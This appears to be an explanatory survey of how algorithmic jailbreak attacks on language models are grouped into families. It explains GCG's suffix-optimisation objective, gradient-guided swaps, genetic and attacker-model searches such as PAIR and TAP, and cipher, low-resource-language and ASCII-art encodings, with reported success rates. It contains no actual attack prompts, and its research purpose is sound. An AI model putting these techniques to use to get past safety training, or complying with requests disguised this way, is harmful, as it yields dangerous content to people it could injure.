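# How algorithmic jailbreak attacks on language models are classified into families

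## What is an algorithmic jailbreak, and by which properties can attacks be told apart?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn during training to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recounts that people found the early jailbreaks by refining prompts by hand, and that researchers gathered more from Reddit and Discord. This work is slow, and research has largely moved on to automating it. An algorithmic jailbreak is an attack in which a program produces or selects the input that gets past the model's refusals.

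In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, Zhou, Sun and Meng collected 43 jailbreak methods from 36 papers, even after leaving out minor variations and anything without quantitative tests. To keep track of so many attacks, researchers sort them into families. A family is a group of attacks that share a value on a stated criterion, such as the access an attacker needs. Different surveys use different criteria, so one attack can correctly belong to several families.

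### How a model produces an answer or a refusal

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model generates refusals the same way as any other text, so an attack works if it shifts the probabilities enough to make an answer more likely than a refusal.

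Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can compute gradients. A gradient shows how strongly and in which direction small changes to the input would move a chosen quantity, such as the probability that the reply opens with agreement. This helps an attacker guess which token to swap. An attacker who can only type into a chat window doesn't have this information.

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns language from a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback moves its replies towards what people prefer. The model learns to refuse mainly in the later stages. Safety data covers only some of the kinds of text that the model learned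 to read in pre-training, and many attacks exploit that gap.

### A formal definition

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, define a jailbreak in three lines. Let M_a be a safety-trained model, which takes a prompt and returns a response, and let P_harm be a harmful prompt that it would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T to that prompt and sends the result:

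P_j = T(P_harm)

R_t = M_a(P_j)

The attack succeeds if Judge(R_t, P_harm) = true.

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether the response counts as a success. It compares the response with the original request and never receives P_j. If T has turned the request into cipher text, for example, it would be hard to tell from that text whether a response fulfils the request's intent, but the judge can check the response against the original question.

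Under this definition, classifying jailbreaks means classifying transformations, either by what T does to the text or by how the attacker found it. The definition also excludes some attacks. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot fine-tune the model, access its training data or pre-fill its reply (write the first words of the answer for the model). Other researchers define jailbreaks more broadly. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) includes a group of "non-prompt based" jailbreaks that interfere with how the model generates tokens, and *Activation Surgery* (2026) presents a jailbreak that acts on the model's internals and leaves the prompt unchanged. In such cases, T does nothing and the attacker changes M_a instead.

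### Judges and the attack success rate

Papers usually report an attack's performance as its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge rules that the attack obtained the forbidden answer. The figure depends a good deal on the judge. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compares how several benchmarks score responses. HarmBench uses specialised classifiers, and JailbreakBench uses a language model to label responses safe or unsafe. JailTrickBench combines a check for stock refusal openings with a model's score. StrongREJECT also rates how specific and convincing a response is, because a reply can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticises ASR in general for ignoring the quality of the harmful answer.

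A judge that only searches for refusal phrases would count some failed cipher attacks as successes. In *MetaCipher*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) built a judge that separates success from three kinds of failure: the model refuses, it decodes the message wrongly, or it gives advice too general to serve the request. In their example of wrong decoding, the model answers a question about a bomb with instructions for baking bread, which a search for refusal phrases would count as a success. Language models are imperfect judges too. Maple and colleagues found that theirs tended to label safe responses unsafe.

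Even when the judge and the attack stay the same, the attack success rate (ASR) can change greatly with the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran three attacks against seven open models and changed only the system prompt, using alternatives that described personality traits unrelated to safety. The ASR of one attack on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%, while that of another on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. The personality descriptions were not jailbreaks in their own right, since harmful requests sent without an attack failed every time under all the system prompts.

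A high ASR also means less if the model answers some harmful requests without being attacked. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems and found an unsafe-response rate of 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Because an ASR depends on the model, the configuration and the judge as well as the attack, it is risky to compare families using figures from separate papers.

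### Prompt injection and hazards

Jailbreaking overlaps with prompt injection, and researchers disagree about the boundary between them. Verma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, a user's input overrides the application developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the application will read, such as a web page. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) treats jailbreaking as one category of prompt injection. Maple and colleagues define jailbreaks as attacks that aim to evade a safety policy, and they exclude benchmarks of prompt injection against software agents from their scope.

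The attacker's aim is the better dividing line. HackAPrompt, a competition that Verma and colleagues discuss, collected more than 600,000 adversarial prompts from people trying to make models ignore their instructions and print a set phrase or a hidden key. Jailbreakers use many of the same tricks, but the set phrase was harmless, so there was no P_harm and therefore no jailbreak under the formal definition.

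Maple and colleagues also distinguish the attack from the hazard. A hazard is a category of harm, such as violent crime or a privacy violation, and an attack is the mechanism that induces the model to produce it. In the notation above, the hazard belongs to P_harm and the attack to T. Their benchmark has 24 test requests for each of eleven hazards, and each request is sent first in plain form and then transformed. The benchmark can pair any attack with any hazard, so a list of attack families doesn't show which harms are at stake.

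### Manual and algorithmic attacks

A typical automated attack includes manual work, so the line between manual and algorithmic attacks is not sharp. *RedAgent* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. A person writes a template, x_0, designed to draw out forbidden answers. A program has a language model alter it, by swapping synonyms or rearranging the syntax, which gives x_1. The program sends x_1 to the target model and passes the response, y_1, to a judge. If the response falls short, the program uses it to produce x_2, and repeats the process until a version works or the budget runs out.

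Some attacks use a program to refine prompt templates written by people. They are algorithmic on the definition given here because the program chooses the prompt that finally works, though much of the wording may be a person's. *RedAgent* notes that how well these refined prompts work depends heavily on the template. GPTFuzzer is a well-known attack of this kind. According to *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), it starts from human-written templates and applies five operations to them: generation, crossover, expansion, shortening and rephrasing.

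A program can contribute even less, only applying jailbreaks that people invented. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tests 28 such jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, who attack systems to find their faults. Software inserts the request into each jailbreak's template and, for the 19 that use ciphers, encodes it. In greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), by contrast, the program generates most of the attack itself, using gradients to build a string of tokens that often reads as gibberish no person would think to type.

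Xu and colleagues' 2026 *SoK* compares 34 attacks and records whether an algorithm or human-designed rules mainly generate the prompt. It concludes that most attacks still rely heavily on human-guided strategies. "Algorithmic" is best read as a threshold that an attack meets once a program produces or picks the final input.

### The criteria that taxonomies use

Eight properties recur in published taxonomies. The table rates two attacks, PAIR and CipherChat, on these properties, mostly following Zhou and colleagues and the 2026 *SoK*. In PAIR, one language model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge model assesses the answer, and the first model revises the prompt. CipherChat puts the request into a cipher and sends it to the target.

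| Criterion | Values in use | PAIR | CipherChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | White-box, grey-box, black-box | Black-box | Black-box |
| Feedback signal | Gradient, token probability, judge's score, none | Judge's score | None |
| Search procedure | Gradient-guided swaps, genetic algorithm, refinement by a language model, none | Refinement by a language model | None |
| Unit edited | Token, whole prompt | Whole prompt | Whole prompt |
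| Form of the finished prompt | Natural language, perturbed or encoded text | Natural language | Encoded text |
| Weakness exploited | Gaps in training data, learned patterns of human behaviour, limited attention, dependence on the reply's opening words | Learned patterns, limited attention | Gaps in training data, limited attention |
| Number of turns | One, several | One per attempt | One |
| What is altered | Prompt, decoding, weights or activations | Prompt | Prompt |

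Access means what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker sees the weights and gradients, a grey-box attacker sees partial signals such as token probabilities, and a black-box attacker sees only the text that the model returns. In practice, these levels are not strictly separate. An attacker can compute gradients on an open model and try the resulting attack on a closed one, and Verma and colleagues describe how a setting in some commercial interfaces let outsiders work out token probabilities that the provider had not meant to show.

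The feedback signal is what the attacker measures to compare attempts, and the search procedure is how the attacker uses that measurement to produce the next attempt. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts automated attacks by search procedure. For example, it groups together all attacks that use a genetic algorithm, even if they produce mutations in different ways. A genetic algorithm breeds new prompts from a population of old ones. The paper also sorts jailbreak prompts into seven other families by the mechanism they use, so a single prompt can have one label for how it was produced and another for how it works.

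The term "turns" is somewhat confusing because an attack can need many queries without holding a conversation. PAIR, for example, may try dozens of prompts, each a fresh attempt. Zhou and colleagues therefore rate it as iterative, but the 2026 *SoK* does not classify it as multi-round, a type reserved for attacks that steer the model gradually over a dialogue.

The weakness an attack exploits is the least certain entry in the table because it is a theory of why the attack works, whereas the access an attack needs can be read from its code. Zhou and colleagues had all three authors label every attack separately and then settle their disagreements. This makes the labels consistent, but it doesn't show that the theory is right.

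An attack's value on one criterion does not determine its value on another. PAIR and CipherChat match on access, the unit edited and what they alter, but differ in feedback, search and form. GCG and Best-of-N, an attack that tries many small surface edits, both work at the level of tokens, but GCG requires the model's weights, while Best-of-N only requires a way to send prompts. AutoDAN and GCG both require white-box access, but only AutoDAN's prompts read as ordinary language.

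The criteria can still be correlated in practice. Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.57 between searching through patterns of human behaviour and querying the target repeatedly, which is to be expected because a search usually takes more than one try.

### Where the three family names come from

An optimisation-based attack changes its input step by step to score better on a measured objective. The term "side-channel attack" has two senses. In the encoding sense, the attack puts the request in a form that safety training covered poorly, such as a cipher or a rare language. In the leaked-signal sense, it relies on information that the system reveals unintentionally, outside its normal answer. Researchers define a distribution-based attack by a probability distribution, which may be that of the model's training inputs, the attack prompts or the model's outputs.

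These three labels come from separate parts of the literature, and no single paper appears to have proposed them as one scheme. "Optimisation-based" is the most settled. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) uses it for attacks that revise a prompt over several steps rather than apply a pre-defined strategy once. But *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) limits the term to attacks that use the target's gradients or output scores, which would exclude PAIR.

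"Side-channel" appears in the title of *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), which discusses jailbreaks by cipher, Morse code and translation. In computer security, the term normally refers to information leaks. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) uses it in that sense for a method that crafts misleading inputs to neural networks from processing time alone. The distribution label is usually "long-tail distribution". *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) uses that phrase for rare prompts on which the model had no explicit training.

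The closest published threefold division is in *You Know What I'm Saying* (2024), which separates human-designed attacks, long-tail encoding and prompt optimisation. Its second category merges two of the three labels by grouping ciphers and rare languages under a distributional name, "long-tail". *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) divides attacks into optimisation-, persuasion- and encoding-based, and *DoubtProbe* (2026) divides them into manual, optimisation- or search-based, and automated or structure-heavy. Optimisation is the only category that appears in all three papers.

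The three labels also rest on different criteria. "Optimisation-based" describes a search procedure. "Side-channel" describes the form of the prompt when it refers to encoding, and the feedback signal when it refers to leaked signals. "Distribution-based" most often refers to a weakness, the thin coverage of unusual inputs in training. One attack can fit all three labels. For example, EvoJail, the system in *Evolving Jailbreaks* (2026), uses an evolutionary search to find pairs of encryption and decryption procedures, and the paper classes the results as long-tail distribution attacks.

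## What makes an attack optimisation-based?

An optimisation-based attack has three parts: a set of candidate inputs, an objective that ranks the candidates tried, and a rule that uses the results to choose the next candidate.

The rule for using measured results to choose the next attempt is the part that automated attacks most often lack. CipherChat has no use for such a rule because it encodes a request and sends it without measuring anything. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (2026) describes Best-of-N as sampling random alterations of a prompt, such as changes in capitalisation, until one draws out a harmful response. Each response has to be checked, but the result only determines when the program stops. Best-of-N therefore fails the test, because each new alteration is as random as the last. It would pass if the program kept the best-scoring alterations and built on them, as the adaptive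 attacks of Andriushchenko and colleagues do with random token changes.

An attack can be optimisation-based without using gradients, and its measurements can come from any source. A search guided by a leaked signal can therefore be both an optimisation-based attack and a side-channel attack.

### The objective of GCG

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the usual example of the family. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a string of tokens that the program may change freely.

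The program needs a score for comparing suffixes. GCG uses the probability that the reply starts with a compliant opening, a short phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. The reasoning is that a model that has begun to comply will probably continue. Zou and colleagues decided against using the probability of one specific harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and the model may give others a higher probability than the one the attacker wrote. A fixed answer would also tie the suffix to a single request, and they wanted suffixes that worked for many.

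The target opening restates the request because a suffix could elicit a mere word of agreement by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke instead.

Written as a formula, the objective is the negative log-probability of the opening:

L(x) = −log p(y_1, …, y_M | x) = −[log p(y_1 | x) + log p(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log p(y_M | x, y_1, …, y_{M−1})]

Here x is the request with its suffix, and y_1 to y_M are the tokens of the opening. The probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the minus sign makes the result a loss, which the attack tries to minimise. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to start with the opening.

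Suppose an opening has two tokens. With the current suffix, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.01 and the second, once the first is in place, a probability of 0.5. The opening has a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the loss is −ln 0.005 = 5.30. If changing one token of the suffix raises the first probability to 0.04 and leaves the second at 0.5, the opening's probability rises to 0.02 and the loss falls to 3.91.

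The model would still start with this opening only once in 50 attempts, so someone reading its replies would probably see a refusal both before and after the change. But the loss still falls, which lets the search make progress long before any reply looks different. The loss also favours raising the probability of the least likely token. Raising the second probability from 0.5 to 1 would only have lowered the loss to 4.61.

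### Why gradients only suggest token swaps

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^125 possible suffixes of 25 tokens. Even testing every change to a single token would take 2.5 million runs of the model for each step of the search.

GCG uses gradients to shortlist token swaps. A token can be written as a list with one entry for each item in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 for all the others. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if one of those zeros rose slightly. At every position in the suffix, GCG shortlists the tokens with the largest predicted fall in loss. It then runs the model on a random sample of these swaps to compute the true loss for each, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss.

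The model runs are necessary because the gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a token is a large one. The entry for the new token jumps from 0 to 1, and the entry for the old token drops from 1 to 0. In the toy case, the loss predicted from the gradient might be 3.2 for one swap and 4.5 for another, while the true losses are 6.1 and 3.91. A program that relied on the gradient alone would choose the first swap and make the suffix worse.

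The gradient may contribute less to GCG than the attack's name implies. In *May I have your Attention*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) compared GCG with a version that chose candidates at random but checked them in the same way. Over 50 examples, the version with gradients won about as often as it lost. A single run could show a large gap, but the gap shrank when they averaged several runs with different starting points. They tested prompt injection with one harmless word as the target, so the result may not carry over to jailbreaks. If it does, GCG's success depends mostly on the exact check of its candidates.

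The choice of candidates matters. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an older method that also uses gradients but chooses in advance which position to change. With the same number of model evaluations per step, GCG got the open model Vicuna-7B to produce an exact target string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

GCG needs white-box access only for the search. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found suffixes on open models and tried several of them on each request to a closed model. At least one worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Most papers call GCG white-box, which describes the search, but *Guarding the Guardrails* can list these suffixes as a black-box example because they can be sent to a model without access to its internals.

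Opinion of gradient search has become less favourable since these results. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, say gradient-based attacks are still unreliable because a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably, and they generally recommend methods that work on text directly. Researchers are still developing gradient search, though, and *TACS* (August 2026) proposes a new way to select candidates in its suffix searches.

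### Continuous relaxation

Another way to handle the enormous number of possible strings is continuous relaxation, which temporarily treats tokens as continuous. Each position in the suffix holds a blend of many tokens, with weights that add up to 1. The program can adjust these weights smoothly, so it can use the gradient directly instead of testing swaps.

At the end of the search, each blend must be rounded to a single token, because a model's text input accepts only whole tokens. If a position has settled on 40% of one token, 35% of another and 25% of a third, rounding it to the first token discards 60% of the blend. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, report that the loss rises sharply after this rounding. Their method, ADC, limits how many tokens each blend may contain and tightens the limit as the model gets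 more of the target opening right. By the end, each blend is nearly a single token, so rounding changes little.

The relaxation methods PEZ and GBDA produced no exact target strings in Zou and colleagues' 2023 comparison. ADC, a later relaxation method, succeeded on 96.2% of requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 53.8% for GCG, and used slightly less computation.

Relaxation, like GCG, needs white-box access. The finished prompt is often a string of unrelated tokens, but it can be made readable. In *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe COLD, which adds fluency to the objective, and ASETF, which uses a language model to translate the optimised embeddings into readable text.

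### Genetic search and fuzzing

Two methods from different branches of the family share the name AutoDAN. The one by Liu and colleagues is a genetic search. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as starting with jailbreak prompts that people wrote, swapping sentences and paragraphs between them, and having a language model reword the results. The better prompts go on to the next round. They read as ordinary language because they are derived from prompts that people wrote.

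This AutoDAN has the same objective as GCG, the likelihood of a compliant opening, and differs only in how it searches. Most papers describe it as white-box, but *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that it needs the target's output probabilities and no gradients, which makes it grey-box under the definitions used here.

Two different attacks share the name AutoDAN, which can make their results seem to conflict. The AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues is a gradient method. Yi and colleagues explain that it builds a suffix one token at a time, choosing each token for its effect on the target and its readability, and they give its best success rate on Llama-2 as 35%. For the AutoDAN of Liu and colleagues, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured 51% on Llama-2-7B in *EasyJailbreak*, a software framework for running published attacks. A later system, AutoDAN-Turbo, searches by continually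 exploring new attack strategies, according to *TACS*.

GPTFuzzer alters human-written templates. It is based on fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it altered inputs until something breaks. A trained classifier evaluates the target's replies, and earlier results influence which template the program alters next, so GPTFuzzer counts as optimisation-based. It needs only black-box access because the classifier uses only text. *Guarding the Guardrails* groups it with Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN because both maintain a population of prompts and select from it.

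### Refinement by an attacker model

In PAIR, a language model writes and revises the candidate prompts, so no one has to supply a template to mutate.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends PAIR by following several lines of revision at once. Before prompts reach the target, a second model, the evaluator, discards those that look unlikely to succeed, which saves queries. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) describes PAIR as a single chain of TAP, without branching or pruning.

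Both attacks are black-box and produce fluent prompts. An attacker model can also use techniques of persuasion or disguise, while GCG's search is guided only by the loss. Related attacks, including AdvPrompter and AmpleGCG, train a model to generate suffixes and are better treated as distributions of prompts.

| Search procedure | Example | Signal | Access during the search | Prompt produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
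| Gradient-guided token search | GCG | Gradient, then exact loss | White-box | Request plus a suffix, often gibberish |
| Gradient-guided token search | AutoDAN (Zhu and colleagues) | Gradient and readability | White-box | Request plus a readable suffix |
| Continuous relaxation | ADC | Gradient | White-box | Request plus a string of tokens |
| Genetic search | AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | Probability of a compliant opening | Grey-box, usually labelled white-box | Fluent text descended from prompts people wrote |
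| Fuzzing | GPTFuzzer | Classifier's verdict | Black-box | Altered version of a template people wrote |
| Refinement by an attacker model | PAIR, TAP | Judge's score | Black-box | Newly written natural language |

### Narrow and broad definitions

Researchers agree that GCG relies on optimisation. They disagree about PAIR, and the disagreement comes from how much each definition admits.

Narrow definitions restrict either the signal an attack uses or who writes the prompt, and the two restrictions are easy to confuse. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* restricts the signal by requiring gradients or output scores, so the objective has to be numerical and computed over tokens. *TAO-Attack* (2026) allows gradients or "score-based optimization" but places PAIR and TAP in a separate group because they use a language model as the attacker.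 PAIR is excluded for that reason even though it works from scores.

The two versions differ on ECHO, the attack that Wu and colleagues propose. It uses only the target's text, so it fails the restriction on signals, but Wu and colleagues class it as optimisation because no attacker model writes its prompts. Their rule is hard to apply consistently. They place GPTFuzzer among the attacks that a language model generates and record AutoDAN as needing no such model, although *Guarding the Guardrails* describes both as using an auxiliary language model to produce variations.

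Broad definitions count any attack that uses a feedback loop as optimisation-based. *EasyJailbreak* puts GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and PAIR under "Prompt Optimization", and *Compositional Jailbreaking* describes GCG, PAIR and TAP as search or optimisation over prompts. *EasyJailbreak* also includes persuasive adversarial prompts, in which a language model rephrases the request using persuasion techniques. A rephrasing that is never scored and revised would not meet the feedback-loop definition.

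Nasr and colleagues give the broadest description, a four-step optimisation loop that covers gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and human red-teaming. Their human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition. The description is fair, since people do revise their prompts in response to the model's replies, but it is too broad to separate algorithmic attacks from manual ones.

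Some papers reverse the narrow definitions, which all include GCG and exclude PAIR. *Safe2Harm* (2025) divides attacks into "White-box Gradient-based", which includes GCG, and "Black-box Optimization-based", which includes PAIR. *AutoJailbreak* (2024) calls both kinds optimisation but separates gradient attacks from a "dynamic optimization" group that contains genetic attacks, PAIR and TAP.

The label's use can even vary within a single paper. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, call a variant of TAP "optimization-driven" in their abstract, but in their taxonomy they classify TAP under attacks based on language models, separately from the gradient-based ones.

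*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides these attacks differently. Its "feedback-based" attacks, including GCG and PAIR, make targeted changes in response to a gradient or a score. Its "heuristic-based" attacks, including AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, rely on mutation or random search and need a human-written prompt to start from. Both groups count as optimisation-based, since mutation also needs a score to determine which prompts to keep.

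*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) avoids the question by treating optimisation as a way of discovering attacks and not as a type of attack. This makes sense because a finished prompt doesn't show how it was found. A prompt that PAIR generated might work by persuasion, and a person could have written the same words. The paper's category for optimisation methods has 77 entries, of which 26 are gradient-based and 36 use a language model as the attacker.

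| Source | GCG | AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ECHO* | Optimisation | Optimisation | Generated by a language model |
| *Safe2Harm* | White-box gradient-based | White-box gradient-based | Black-box optimisation-based |
| *EasyJailbreak* | Prompt optimisation | Prompt optimisation | Prompt optimisation |
| Chu and colleagues | Feedback-based | Heuristic-based | Feedback-based |
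| *Talk is (Not) Cheap* | Gradient-based | Language model as attacker | Language model as attacker |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | Feedback-driven optimisation | Genetic algorithm | Refinement by a language model |

PAIR doesn't meet either narrow definition, because it uses no gradients or token probabilities and a language model writes its prompts. It clearly meets the broad definition because it has a feedback loop.

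PAIR clearly meets only two parts of the three-part membership test. Its objective is the judge's score, and its candidates are all the prompts that the attacker model could write. It may not meet the third part, which requires a rule for choosing the next candidate. GCG's program compares losses and keeps the candidate with the lowest, so the measurements determine which candidate comes next. PAIR gives the score to the attacker model, which may use it well, misread it or ignore it.

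The kind of score matters too. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes PAIR as using the judge's scores to improve its prompt, while *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* describes the judge as giving a binary verdict on whether a jailbreak has occurred. A binary score can't show that one failed prompt came closer than another, so the attacker model has to work out from the reply how to improve the prompt. A graded score lets PAIR measure progress between failed attempts and use it to revise the prompt.

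On balance, PAIR belongs in the optimisation-based family, but the case for TAP is stronger because *EasyJailbreak*'s implementation of TAP includes a component that selects prompts by their scores, which its implementation of PAIR lacks.

The broad definition is more useful for classification. Requiring gradients or token probabilities mostly repeats the access criterion, because it picks out white-box and grey-box attacks. Excluding attacker models confuses how an attack proposes candidates with how it chooses among them. Nasr and colleagues' own search attack, for example, is a genetic algorithm whose mutations come from a language model. However, the broad definition groups GCG with PAIR, although they differ in access, signal and form of prompt. Since the family name indicates only that an attack searches, it is worth naming the search procedure as well.

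### Does the usual objective measure the right thing?

GCG's loss depends only on how the reply begins, so a reply that agrees to help and then offers only vague generalities would score as well as one that gives full instructions. Critics call this objective a compliance proxy because it uses willingness to comply as a stand-in for a harmful answer.

Early evaluations could hide the problem. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases. An agreeable but empty reply could meet both the search objective and this test.

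A lower loss doesn't always make an attack work better on other models. When Zou and colleagues tried their suffixes on closed models, success rose during the first half of the search and then began to decline, even though the loss on the open models used in the search did not go back up. They suspected overfitting, meaning that the suffix had become too specialised to those open models.

Wu and colleagues credit two earlier methods, DSN and AdvPrefix, with showing that prompts can score well on the opening and still produce incomplete or unfaithful answers. DSN also penalised refusal words, and AdvPrefix chose a different opening for each model, but both still scored the model's tendency to comply.

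ECHO makes small changes to the wording of a request and scores the target's whole reply after each change. A small model called HarmSig rates how harmful the reply is from 0 to 1, and the search keeps a set of the best prompts and builds on those. Wu and colleagues trained HarmSig on 29,744 replies to jailbreak attempts, each labelled with the average score from three larger models. ECHO needs no gradients, token probabilities or target opening.

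This is less new under the broad definition, because PAIR's judge already evaluated the target's reply. The criticism therefore applies most directly to attacks that count as optimisation-based under narrow definitions. It also partly applies to PAIR, which Wu and colleagues note uses a fixed compliant opening as a target too.

To test whether the objective made the difference, Wu and colleagues kept ECHO's search and changed only the scorer. They used 100 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B and had a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark judge the final answers. The ASR was 1% with random scores, 2% when the scorer counted words from the request that reappeared in the reply, 8% when it used the probability of a compliant opening, and 59% with HarmSig. On StrongREJECT, which rates how usable a harmful answer is on a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.253 for the compliant opening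 and 0.793 for HarmSig. These two scorers took almost the same time per request.

That is good evidence that the objective matters, but the comparison favours HarmSig. Wu and colleagues chose how often the search used each kind of edit by maximising HarmSig's scores, then used the same settings for the other scorers. The compliance proxy also guided changes of wording, which is a different search from the one GCG runs.

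The search procedure mattered about as much as the objective. In another test, Wu and colleagues kept HarmSig as the scorer and varied the search. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse prompt in the hope of finding a better one later, reached 5%. A greedy search that always built on the single best prompt reached 21%. Keeping several prompts at once raised this to 48%, and the full ECHO search reached 59%.

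In the main experiment, ECHO was tested on five open models with 520 requests each. Its attack success rate ranged from 75.19% to 89.23% when the best of 25 saved prompts was counted for each request. With a single prompt, it ranged from 52.69% to 71.92%, and ECHO still beat the other attacks on four of the five models. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it reached 65.96% with one prompt, compared with 30.00% for GCG and 0.58% for AutoDAN.

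HarmSig is itself a proxy, and a search could optimise it without producing anything harmful. To check for this, Wu and colleagues had two people judge 200 of the answers without seeing any automated scores. The judges rated 70.5% and 72.5% of the answers successful, close to the HarmBench classifier's 71.0%.

The open models in these tests are well behind the frontier, and ECHO needs many queries, averaging 877 per request on Llama-2-7B. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with prompts they had found on Llama-2-7B, and did not run the search against a closed model. The ASR on GPT-5.4 was 0% with one prompt per request and 10% with the best of 25.

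## What does "side-channel" mean for a jailbreak?

In computer security, a side channel is a way that a system leaks information other than through its intended output. Suppose a program checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. It only answers "accepted" or "rejected", but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. An attacker who times the answers can work out the password character by character.

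Papers on jailbreaks use "side-channel" in two senses, only one of which matches this definition. Verma and colleagues take the term from the security literature and apply it to leaks. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies it to ciphers and rare languages. That paper also divides jailbreak research into optimisation, "side-channel communication" and distribution-based methods, so the three family names have a published source as a single scheme.

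In the attacks that Zeng and colleagues have in mind, the attacker sends a request into the model by an unusual route, and no information leaks out as it normally would through a side channel. Security researchers have a closer term, "covert channel", for a route that someone deliberately uses to pass messages that a monitor won't notice.

### Encoded requests

In the encoding sense, the request is written in a form that the model can read but safety training covered poorly. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, built CipherChat to test whether safety training in ordinary language carries over to ciphers. CipherChat prompts the model to converse in a cipher and includes an explanation of the cipher and a few enciphered examples of harmful answers. It then sends the enciphered request and decodes the reply by a fixed rule.

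Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 kinds of unsafe request. When requests about crime were written in the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies 73.4% of the time. It gave none when the same requests were in plain English. The cipher prompts also included harmful examples, which could have caused the difference, so the researchers tried those examples in plain English without mentioning a cipher. GPT-4 then gave unsafe replies only 1.0% of the time.

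A variant called SelfCipher makes this result harder to interpret. SelfCipher tells the model that the conversation is in cipher, but the request, the examples and the reply are all in ordinary language. GPT-4's unsafe rate on the English crime requests was still 70.9%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the prompt brings out a "secret cipher" inside the model. A simpler explanation is that the role play and the harmful examples together produce the unsafe replies, without any real cipher. SelfCipher also encodes nothing, so the form of its prompt doesn't place it in the encoding family.

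Low-resource languages are those with little text online, such as Zulu. An attacker can translate a request into one without having to explain a code, because the model learned some of the language in pre-training. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* reports that translating failed jailbreak prompts into such languages can get them past GPT-4's safeguards. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) conclude that safety training is particularly ineffective in these languages. Which languages count depends on the model. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) lists Swahili and Zulu, plus Russian and Spanish for some models.

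ArtPrompt encodes only the sensitive words in a request, drawing them as ASCII art (large letters made of keyboard characters). A person can recognise a drawn word at a glance, but a language model receives a long run of symbols and has to work out what they depict.

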